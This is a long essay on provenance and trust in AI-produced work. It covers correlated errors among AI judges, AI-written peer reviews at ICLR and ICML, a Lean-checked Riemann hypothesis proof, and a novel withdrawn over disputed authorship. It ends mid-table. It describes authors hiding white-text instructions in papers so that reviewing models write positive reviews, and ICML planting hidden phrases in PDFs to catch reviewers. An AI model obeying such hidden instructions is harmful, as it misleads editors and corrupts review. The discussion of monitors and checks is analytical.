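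But independence matters a lot when the aim is to catch the few errors that remain. Suppose a company uses a judge to watch for harmful actions by its models, and the judge misses 20 of every 1,000. A second judge with the same error rate would miss fewer than one of those 20 on average if its errors were independent, but all 20 if it made the same errors. Better judges won't necessarily solve this problem, since the mistakes of more capable models seem to be more alike. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the less accurate model of a pair exposed about two-fifths of the better one's mistakes, which is useful but leaves most of them undetected.

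Choosing the more accurate judge also requires knowing which one it is. Goldman thought that a track record might be the best evidence a novice could have about an expert, and he explained how a novice could check one. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. Developers can test AI judges similarly, for example by recording which programs a judge approves and checking which ones later fail.

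### What an evaluation report should disclose

Anyone who relies on AI judges, whether to rank models or to review conference papers, should tell readers more than how many judges there were and how often they agreed. The most useful details are:

- which models served as judges, in which versions and with what instructions
- whether any judge assessed its own output or a close relative's, or learned from text that such a model wrote
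- how accurate each judge was on a sample with known answers, with separate figures for each model it assessed
- how often the judges made the same mistake, and the effective number of judges on the panel
- where the known answers came from, and whether the people who supplied them used a model

The separate figures matter because the same judge can overrate one model and underrate another, as Kim and colleagues found. Kohli recommends caution whenever the effective number is less than half the panel's size. Goel and colleagues want researchers to publish models' answers to individual questions as well as their overall scores, which would let outsiders calculate how similar the models' mistakes are. *SynthAVE* already reports the effective number, 2.6, alongside the full panel size of 21, and attributes the panel's reliability to a few distinct patterns of error.

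The sample with known answers doesn't have to be very large. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. False agreement takes more work to measure because only false claims count. Out of 1,000 false claims, two judges with error rates of 10% would both accept about 10 if their errors were independent and about 37 if the correlation were 0.3, so a sample of that size would easily distinguish the two cases. The claims should also resemble those the judges will face in practice, since a pair that rarely errs together on arithmetic may often do so on medical records.

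When nobody can establish the right answers, a developer can still report how often two judges each accepted both a claim and its opposite. That figure is a minimum for how often the judges are wrong together, because they can share a mistake without contradicting themselves.

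## Conference reviews written by models

Scientific conferences also rely on several judges whose mistakes are supposed to differ. In peer review, researchers read a paper by others in their field and tell an editor whether it is correct, new and important. The biggest AI conferences, which publish full papers, each received roughly 20,000 to 30,000 submissions for 2026. At most of them, about four reviewers assess each paper, and a more senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs their reviews as an editor would.

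In late 2025, researchers began to suspect that models had written some reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* reports that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University noticed feedback that was unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses. Neubig offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan the conference for AI-generated text. The head of Pangram, which sells AI detection software, replied the next day.

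### One review in five

ICLR makes its reviews public, so the company Pangram could screen all 75,800 of them. Its software sorts text into five classes: fully human-written, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

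To estimate the error rate, Pangram ran the same software on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT came out. The software wrongly classed about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and one in 10,000 as heavily edited, but none as fully AI-generated. These are the company's own figures, but even if the software had classed one human review in 1,000 as fully AI-generated, that would explain only about 76 of the 15,899. A bigger uncertainty is how many reviewers wrote a review themselves and had a model reword it, since detectors often class such text as machine-written.

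Fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). They were also longer, which Emi attributes to filler. Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers had let the models judge the papers, because a model that only reworded the reviewers' opinions would have left the average unchanged. But reviewers who use models might be more lenient anyway, perhaps because they know less about the subject and hesitate to reject a paper.

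ICLR's rules let reviewers use a model if they disclosed it, and made them responsible for everything they submitted. After the complaints, the organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely machine-written. ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* explains that area chairs could consider this when they flagged low-quality reviews, and that reviewers flagged repeatedly would lose their place in the reviewing pool. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had used a model for the wording but had made reasonable judgements.

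This policy treats AI authorship, like extreme brevity, as a sign that a review may be low quality. An area chair can judge many of a review's criticisms by looking at the paper, but can't tell from the review whether the reviewer looked at it.

### What an editor takes a review to show

Editors take a review as evidence that a qualified person has read the paper, judged it and can answer questions about it. An editor can check a reported error in an equation without relying on the reviewer, but a low score for originality depends on the reviewer's knowledge of earlier work.

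Editors also draw conclusions from what a review leaves out. If a reviewer complains about two graphs and doesn't mention the main proof, the editor will assume the reviewer read the proof and found nothing seriously wrong. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious flaw, and a careful reader finds 70% of such flaws. When a careful reader reports none, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 3%, but it stays at 10% if the reviewer never looked. If a model wrote the review, the chance depends on how often that model finds such flaws, and an editor who doesn't know a model wrote it can't adjust for that.

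Reviewers also have to be available for discussion. At most of these conferences, authors can reply to their reviews, and reviewers may then change their minds. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), the rules of another large machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers from passing a paper to a colleague. The organisers couldn't check the colleague for conflicts of interest, and the colleague couldn't take part in the discussion. A reviewer who submits a model's text without reading it creates a similar problem. The reviewer can paste the authors' reply into the model and send back its output, but the editor will think an expert has considered the reply.

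How much of this evidence survives depends on what the reviewer did with the model.

| What the reviewer did | Has the reviewer read the paper? | Whose judgement is it? | Can the reviewer explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted the model's review unread | Perhaps not | The model's | No |
| Checked the model's review against the paper | Yes | The model's, with the reviewer's corrections | Mostly |
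| Wrote a review and had the model polish it | Yes | The reviewer's | Yes |

A reviewer who submits a model's review can still take the blame for its mistakes, but that doesn't help the editor find them. The review may also be biased. Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers, such as white text on a white background, telling any model reviewing them to write a positive review. ICLR's *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* treats this as collusion and, if the instructions work, holds the reviewer responsible as well as the authors.

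Checking a model's review is a good way to remove false criticisms but not to add missing ones. Suppose a model finds 60% of a paper's serious flaws and a reviewer working alone would find 50%, with each flaw's chance of being caught by one independent of whether the other catches it. If the reviewer only checks the model's list, the review will contain at most 60% of the flaws. If the reviewer reads the paper first and then consults the model, together they will find 80%, though the finished reviews could look much the same.

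A review polished by a model still gives the editor nearly everything they want, as long as the reviewer rereads it. A model can easily change "I wasn't sure about the second experiment" to "the second experiment is unconvincing", which is a different judgement.

### One conference, two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to enforce such distinctions in 2026. Its conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers. Except for a few hundred who joined late, every reviewer who worked under that policy had either chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

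To catch violations, ICML's organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use models. ICML deleted the reviews. It also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these people, who had to review in order to submit their own work. The organisers said they were enforcing an agreement, not judging the quality of the reviews.

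The trap mostly caught people who gave a model the whole PDF and copied out its answer, so many others who used models probably escaped. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 people who had worked on the conference, excluding those already caught. Of the reviewers under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Pangram's software classified only about half of the sampled reviews for conservative-policy papers as human-written.

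ICML also ran an experiment. It moved a random 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either policy to the conservative one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and the two groups' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy.

Despite this, it may still matter who writes the reviews, because the ban changed fewer reviews than one might expect. Pangram's software classed 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers that moved, only 22 percentage points more than the 37% for the rest. If using a model raised a review's score by 0.2 points, the policy would have changed the average by only about 0.04 points, which the results can't rule out. Conferences also tend to accept a similar share of papers each year, so the two policies could have led ICML to accept different papers without much change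 in the total.

NeurIPS's page on its AI-assisted reviewing experiment describes a more direct test planned for 2026. Reviewers who opt in work unaided, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. The organisers record all messages between reviewers and the model, so they don't need a detector to find out who used the model. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked.

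### When everyone knows about the model

Two large projects have used models openly in peer review. In the first, at ICLR 2025, a model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews but didn't review papers itself. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested how to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might answer the reviewer's questions and flagged rude remarks. It wasn't designed to suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the feedback.

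One reviewer asked how a method performed on Meta's Llama models. The system flagged that the paper already included results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. That result is weaker than it looks because the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, and because people tend to rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra text is useless.

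The comparison between the randomly chosen groups is more reliable, but the effects were small. Being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by 14 words on average and authors' replies by 6%. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial therefore offers only modest evidence that feedback improves reviews. However, the reviewers still read the papers, made the judgements and could discuss them, so editors kept everything they rely on.

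The second project added an AI reviewer to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). A system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's stages, which included running code to check calculations and searching for related research. The system then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper. They gave no scores or recommendations, and each paper still had at least two human reviews.

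Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems and to contain technical mistakes. In written comments, they most often criticized the AI reviews' assessment of how new or important a paper was.

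People chose whether to answer the survey, and they knew which reviews were by AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, which may be partly because the AI reviews never recommended rejection. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so there was no control group to test whether the reviews improved decisions. Committee members said in only 13.8% of their responses that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

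The committee's answers suggest that the model's review and a person's would have picked up different things. Committee members agreed in 47% of responses that the AI review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and in 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. In a separate test, the system found 64% of the errors planted in published papers, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single instruction. An editor who receives a model's review from an ordinary reviewer can't know which of these setups produced it.

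### Whether a good AI review beats a careless human one

A reviewer might defend secretly using a model by arguing that its review is better than anything they would write in a hurry, and this may well be true. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), King and Worthington compared AI reviews with those of carefully chosen, well-paid experts on 124 draft papers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged them against the human ones, and former journal editors judged a sample, without knowing which reviews were which. The AI reviews won on every measure and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the experts' reviews.

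King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews, or what would happen if many reviewers switched to AI. The second question matters for provenance because an AI review can be better than the human review it replaces and still make the editor's decision worse.

Suppose half of all papers deserve acceptance. A good model judges 80% of papers correctly. Careless reviewers judge 60% correctly, but their mistakes are independent. The editor receives three reviews that all recommend acceptance.

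| Where the three reviews came from | Chance that the paper deserves acceptance |
|---|---|
| Three careless people | 77% |
| The same model, used by all three reviewers | 80% |
| The model once, and two careless people | 90% |

The model's opinion alone is slightly better evidence than the agreement of three careless reviewers. But if all three reviewers submit the same model's verdict, the second and third reviews add nothing. The editor would do better with one AI review and two careless human ones, because each person still has some chance of noticing what the model missed.

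The bigger problem is that the editor doesn't know the reviews came from one model. If three independent reviewers, each right 80% of the time, all recommended a paper, the editor could be 98% confident in it. An editor who mistakes three reviews by one equally accurate model for independent ones will expect to be wrong about fewer than two such papers in 100, but the real figure is 20.

This could happen often. If the 21% of ICLR reviews that Pangram flagged were spread randomly among papers with four reviews each, about one paper in five had at least two flagged reviews. The reviewers may have used different models, or given the same model different instructions, so the reviews wouldn't always agree. But as with the panels of AI judges, several models can amount to only one or two independent opinions. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, models from OpenAI,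 Google and Anthropic agreed well with each other when rating research abstracts, but only moderately with human experts.

Authors can also get a model's opinion before they submit. For ICLR 2027, Google offered them free feedback from its Paper Assistant Tool, and reviewers can't see that feedback (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). When ICML offered the tool, 31% of survey respondents with experimental results said its feedback had led them to run new experiments. Once authors have fixed the problems a model can find, the editor is likely to learn less from another model's review.

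Labelling AI reviews solves the counting problem without excluding them. AAAI's area chairs could see that each paper had one review by a model and at least two by people, and weigh them accordingly. An editor who wants a model's review can get one for less than a dollar. A reviewer who secretly submits one deprives the editor of an expert's reading, which is much harder to get.

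## A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Editors need reviewers because no program can tell whether an ordinary paper is correct, but a program can check some mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean, but no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematics library, endorsed the certificate.

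Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and encodes the prime numbers. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, every complex number *s* at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version, which gives the same kind of bound for primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

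*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and that almost all of them are wrong. A proof's source therefore matters a great deal before anyone has checked it. Suppose one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct when the author is unknown, and one in two when the author is a leading number theorist. Suppose both proofs then pass a check that accepts every correct proof and only one wrong proof in a million. A reader should then be 99.9% sure of the unknown author's proof and 99.9999% sure of the number theorist's. The author's reputation changes the reader's confidence by about 50 percentage points before the check and by a tenth of a point after it.

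A checked proof therefore comes very close to screening off its source, if the check really is that good.

### What a proof checker verifies

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements in a formal language. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier lines, one saying *A* and the other saying "if *A*, then *B*". The last line is the theorem. For example:

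1. 6 is divisible by 2.
2. If 6 is divisible by 2, then 6 is even.
3. 6 is even.

If the first two lines are axioms or already proved, a program can confirm the third by comparing symbols. It would reject "7 is even" because that doesn't follow from any earlier lines. Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's, but applying them is just as mechanical. Checking the proof doesn't require knowing why the author took a step or whether the author understood it.

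A longer proof takes a computer more time to check, but no single step becomes harder. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the number theorist Michael Rubinstein's own check. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second checking program went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on and found no errors. A human referee could hardly have attempted this, since the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for people, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

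### Whether it is the right theorem

A checker can confirm that the code proves a statement, but not that the statement is the one people have in mind. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean using its natural numbers, which include 0. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

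Lean would not accept any proof of that version. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it can make a hard theorem easy to prove. If a library mistakenly defined the "zeta function" as a function with no zeros, the claim that all its zeros lie on Riemann's line would be trivially true.

A less extreme problem arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A committee of five experts examined the proof and wrote stronger tests, which it passed.

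Checking the statement can be a lot of work. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was easier because experts had already written and vetted a statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code, and two programs confirmed that his code proved exactly that statement.

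A correct formal proof also doesn't establish that the paper published with it is correct. Torres describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids did not correspond to the written proof. The written proof could therefore have a gap even if the Lean proof is flawless.

### The axioms and the checking program

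Every proof starts from axioms, and a bad axiom can make anything provable. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Rubinstein found that Alpöge's results depend only on the three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a false proof that received Lean's usual marks of approval but had an extra axiom on its list.

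Readers must also trust the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step. Few people had found serious bugs in it before 2026, when AI models became very good at looking for them. One such bug was behind July's false "disproof" of Collatz. The volunteers took the usual precaution of checking the Riemann proof with several kernels written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. They also worked from an exported copy that could not run any code, in case Alpöge's files contained something malicious.

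One of those kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. Claude thus helped produce the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This shared origin would be a good reason to discount an AI judge's verdict, but it matters much less here because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and kernels written by others also accepted the Riemann proof. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method.

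*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user. It groups unreviewed AI proofs with the malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them. This seems a sensible precaution, although Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Knowing who wrote a proof can therefore help people decide how strictly to check it, unless they are willing to run the strictest checks every time.

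### Who ran the checks

Most people who believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true haven't checked the code and couldn't easily do so. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier project, 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

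Most readers, then, rely on the testimony of people who say they ran the checks, though they don't have to take Alpöge's or Claude's word that the proof works. That testimony is unusually good. Dozens of people reported compiling the code on their own machines, and they obtained the same exported file. Any of them would have become famous for finding a mistake. Rubinstein published his scripts and a log that includes the problems he ran into, so a sceptic with enough computing power can repeat his work.

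This soon became easier. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after five hours.

### A proof written without AI

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil hurriedly released another proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI". The draft was 940 pages long, and Masullo said it reflected 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Brian Conrad, an expert Vakil trusts, had been reading it closely for months and thought it looked good so far. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo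 to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing it.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the proof with the help of different AI models. Masullo may be able to repair them, and the draft may contain valuable ideas either way. Conrad's opinion was also a good reason to take the draft seriously. But the fact that Masullo wrote it himself didn't assure readers that each step was right. Alpöge's proof that the generalised hypothesis is true doesn't either, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion.

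Human mathematicians often make mistakes. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), an article on the mathematicians' AI blog Proofs and Prompts, Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports on a search for such mistakes. An AI system looked for counterexamples to claims in mathematics papers posted online before peer review.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
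|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording that is literally wrong, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger says many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which would explain the improvement. The later papers may have improved slightly less than it seems, because models often miss the same errors.

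Peer review misses some mistakes. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers, including one of his own. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real.

The Fields Medalist Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs (Lean, 2026). A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in the Lean proof assistant with only minor corrections, even though they did not fully understand it. The check gave Scholze a reason for confidence that writing the proof had not.

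### What a paper used to show about its author

In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) try to explain the unease that one of them, a mathematician, felt while reading a paper by a prominent author. A journal had asked him for a brief opinion on it in late September 2026. As he read, he began to suspect that a model had written all of it. A note at the end disclosed some help from AI but not how much. The paper unsettled him even though he wasn't opposed to AI and didn't think the results were wrong.

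They imagine two identical papers, one written by a person without AI and the other entirely by a model. A reader has the same reasons to accept the theorems in both. But mathematicians used to take a paper as a sign that its author had thought hard about the subject and understood it. A reader who learns that a model wrote the paper can no longer presume this.

Hadari and Koberda distinguish four things mathematicians do. They build knowledge, meaning results with evidence for them. They understand how the ideas in those results depend on each other. They make sense of whole theories by fitting them into the rest of mathematics, which may also have to change. And they figure out which concepts and questions are worth pursuing. When volunteers certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians gained knowledge. They could say why they accepted the theorem, but not yet why the argument works or where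 else its ideas might lead.

Alpöge said openly that he had announced the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and he promised to work on understanding and explaining it. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, also with help from AI. Its second version, dated two days after the announcement, was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove, for which readers have to turn to the Lean code.

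The old presumption that whoever writes a correct proof understands it was never completely safe. Hadari and Koberda point out that a person can write a correct paper by careful but mechanical calculation, without understanding much of what it means. Someone else can study a model's proof until they understand it thoroughly. Suppose 95% of people who prove a theorem unaided can explain its main idea to a student, but only 30% of people who post a model's proof can. A university hiring a teacher should care about that difference, even if Lean has checked both proofs. It could learn more by asking the candidate to explain the theorem at a blackboard.

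The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof nobody understands isn't a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and must give them insight. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know that a theorem is true. But the result seems too useful to call empty, because many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition whether or not anyone has understood Alpöge's code.

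Their complaint is also about whether people can understand a proof, not who wrote it. It would apply equally to 17 million unreadable lines written by a person, but not to an AI proof that people have explained. In October, experts worked through a model's proof of a weaker statement about the zeros of the zeta function, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

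### Which of 722 papers to read

OpenAI published that proof on 6 October 2026 in a set of 722 papers by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If a specialist needs two weeks to read one such paper properly, reading them all would take one person almost 28 years. Mathematicians have to choose which papers to read, and knowing where a paper came from can help them decide.

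When a person spends two years on a theorem, other mathematicians can infer that at least one expert thought it was worth the time. Hadari and Koberda similarly describe a traditional paper as its author's claim that an investigation deserves attention. OpenAI said that almost all its results came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. A paper that cost so little to produce is only weak evidence that anyone finds its subject important.

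Some problems make up for this because mathematicians already care about them. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. An expert in that field would want to read it no matter who or what wrote it. The expert would also want to know that Buzzard found the accompanying Lean code proves only a corollary. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, he counted about 38 for which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

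For papers without a formal proof of the main result, the number of problems the model attempted also matters. Suppose it correctly solves 360 problems and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as solved. If OpenAI gave it 400 problems, there would be fewer than one false solution among the 360 correct ones. If OpenAI gave it 4,000, there would be about 36. A reader who sees only one of the papers can't tell which of these happened. With a formal proof of the right statement, the number of failures doesn't matter, because a false solution would not pass the proof checker.

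The real error rate is still uncertain. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for advanced mathematics, but few people had read most of the papers by then. OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders knew little about how the model had arrived at the others.

A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, partly because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) invites readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him pages of strange new formulas. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the papers because of their origin. But Hardy had only one Ramanujan to read, while mathematicians now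 have to choose which of 722 papers to give their attention to. To cope, they have started holding seminars on individual results and writing their own explanations. A recommendation from someone who has read a paper can replace much of the information they used to get from its author's name.

### Warrant and credit

Who wrote a proof also matters for deciding who deserves credit, meaning recognition for contributing to a theorem. Credit is separate from warrant, which is what entitles a reader to believe the theorem. The committee that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof concluded that the proof was valid but that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Adding the missing citations would be fairer to the earlier researchers but would not make the theorem any more certain.

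AI makes it harder to give credit even when everyone is honest. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical scholar who asks a model for help with an essay and gets a paragraph that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith and the model doesn't mention her, so she gets no credit for her ideas, even though nobody copied her on purpose.

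The scholar could disclose the use of AI and even publish every prompt. Earp and colleagues point out that this would solve only half the problem. Readers would no longer credit the scholar with the paragraph, but they still wouldn't know about Smith. The scholar could search for earlier work that resembles the paragraph, though a resemblance wouldn't prove that the model had drawn on it. Models can also arrive at an old idea by chance, as people do. If the model would have written the same paragraph without Smith's paper, it is much less clear that she has lost anything.

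In an essay, not knowing that an idea came from Smith can also weaken the argument. Earp and colleagues imagine that a later author, García, found a subtle error in Smith's paper, and that another, Müller, corrected it. A reader who doesn't know the idea's source won't find García's objection and may repeat the mistake. A formal proof avoids this problem because the checker would reject any step that repeated Smith's error, whether or not anyone remembered García.

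Citations would still help people understand a formal proof, because the earlier papers often explain in words what the code does in symbols. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Riemann proof uses. Someone can compile such a list from the code, but the code won't show which papers gave Claude the idea of combining those results.

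## A novel withdrawn because its authorship could not be shown

No program can establish who wrote a novel, although a program can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. In July 2026, a book deal worth more than $2 million ended because a question about authorship went unanswered.

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, had submitted a crime novel called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. It follows a man from Lagos who moves to Houston and gets involved with a drug cartel (Arts Lounge NYC, 2026). Vanguard's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026) reports that Minotaur, an imprint of the American publisher Macmillan, won the book in a 14-way auction and planned to publish it in 2028.

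Falade's agent Marc Gerald withdrew the manuscript on 29 July, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). The agents told publishers that they could not "authenticate" how the book had developed from first idea to finished manuscript, but they didn't say a model had written it.

### What each side has said

The agents say they discussed AI with Falade before the auction and accepted his assurance that he hadn't used it to write or edit the book. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that an editor then raised questions, the agents went back to Falade, and parts of his account changed. Duke (2026), in *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, says the editor accused Falade of using AI to write portions of the novel.

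Falade denies this. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for research but not for writing. He also says nobody asked him about AI, which contradicts the agents, and that he never agreed to have the book run through a detector. He has hired a lawyer and still hopes to publish it. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) lists the evidence he says he has: time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development.

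The agents haven't explained publicly which parts of his account changed or why the changes mattered so much. The role of detection software is also unclear. Arts Lounge NYC reports that it raised the concerns, while SmarterArticles reports that Gerald said the agency didn't use any. Both could be true if somebody else ran the software. The public record doesn't establish whether a model wrote any of the novel.

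Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents themselves withdrew the book, since they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. They probably had serious doubts, but perhaps only about whether the deal could survive. If they thought Minotaur was 80% likely to cancel anyway, they gave up only about $60,000 in expected commission. Withdrawing also protected their reputation with editors they will want to sell other books to.

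### How well a detector could possibly do

Anyone who suspects that AI wrote a manuscript might first run it through a detector. "Total variation distance" measures how much human and model writing differ, and that difference limits how well any detector can work.

Suppose we sort pages of crime fiction by style, and people and models produce the styles in these proportions:

| Style of the page | People | Models |
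|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 20% |
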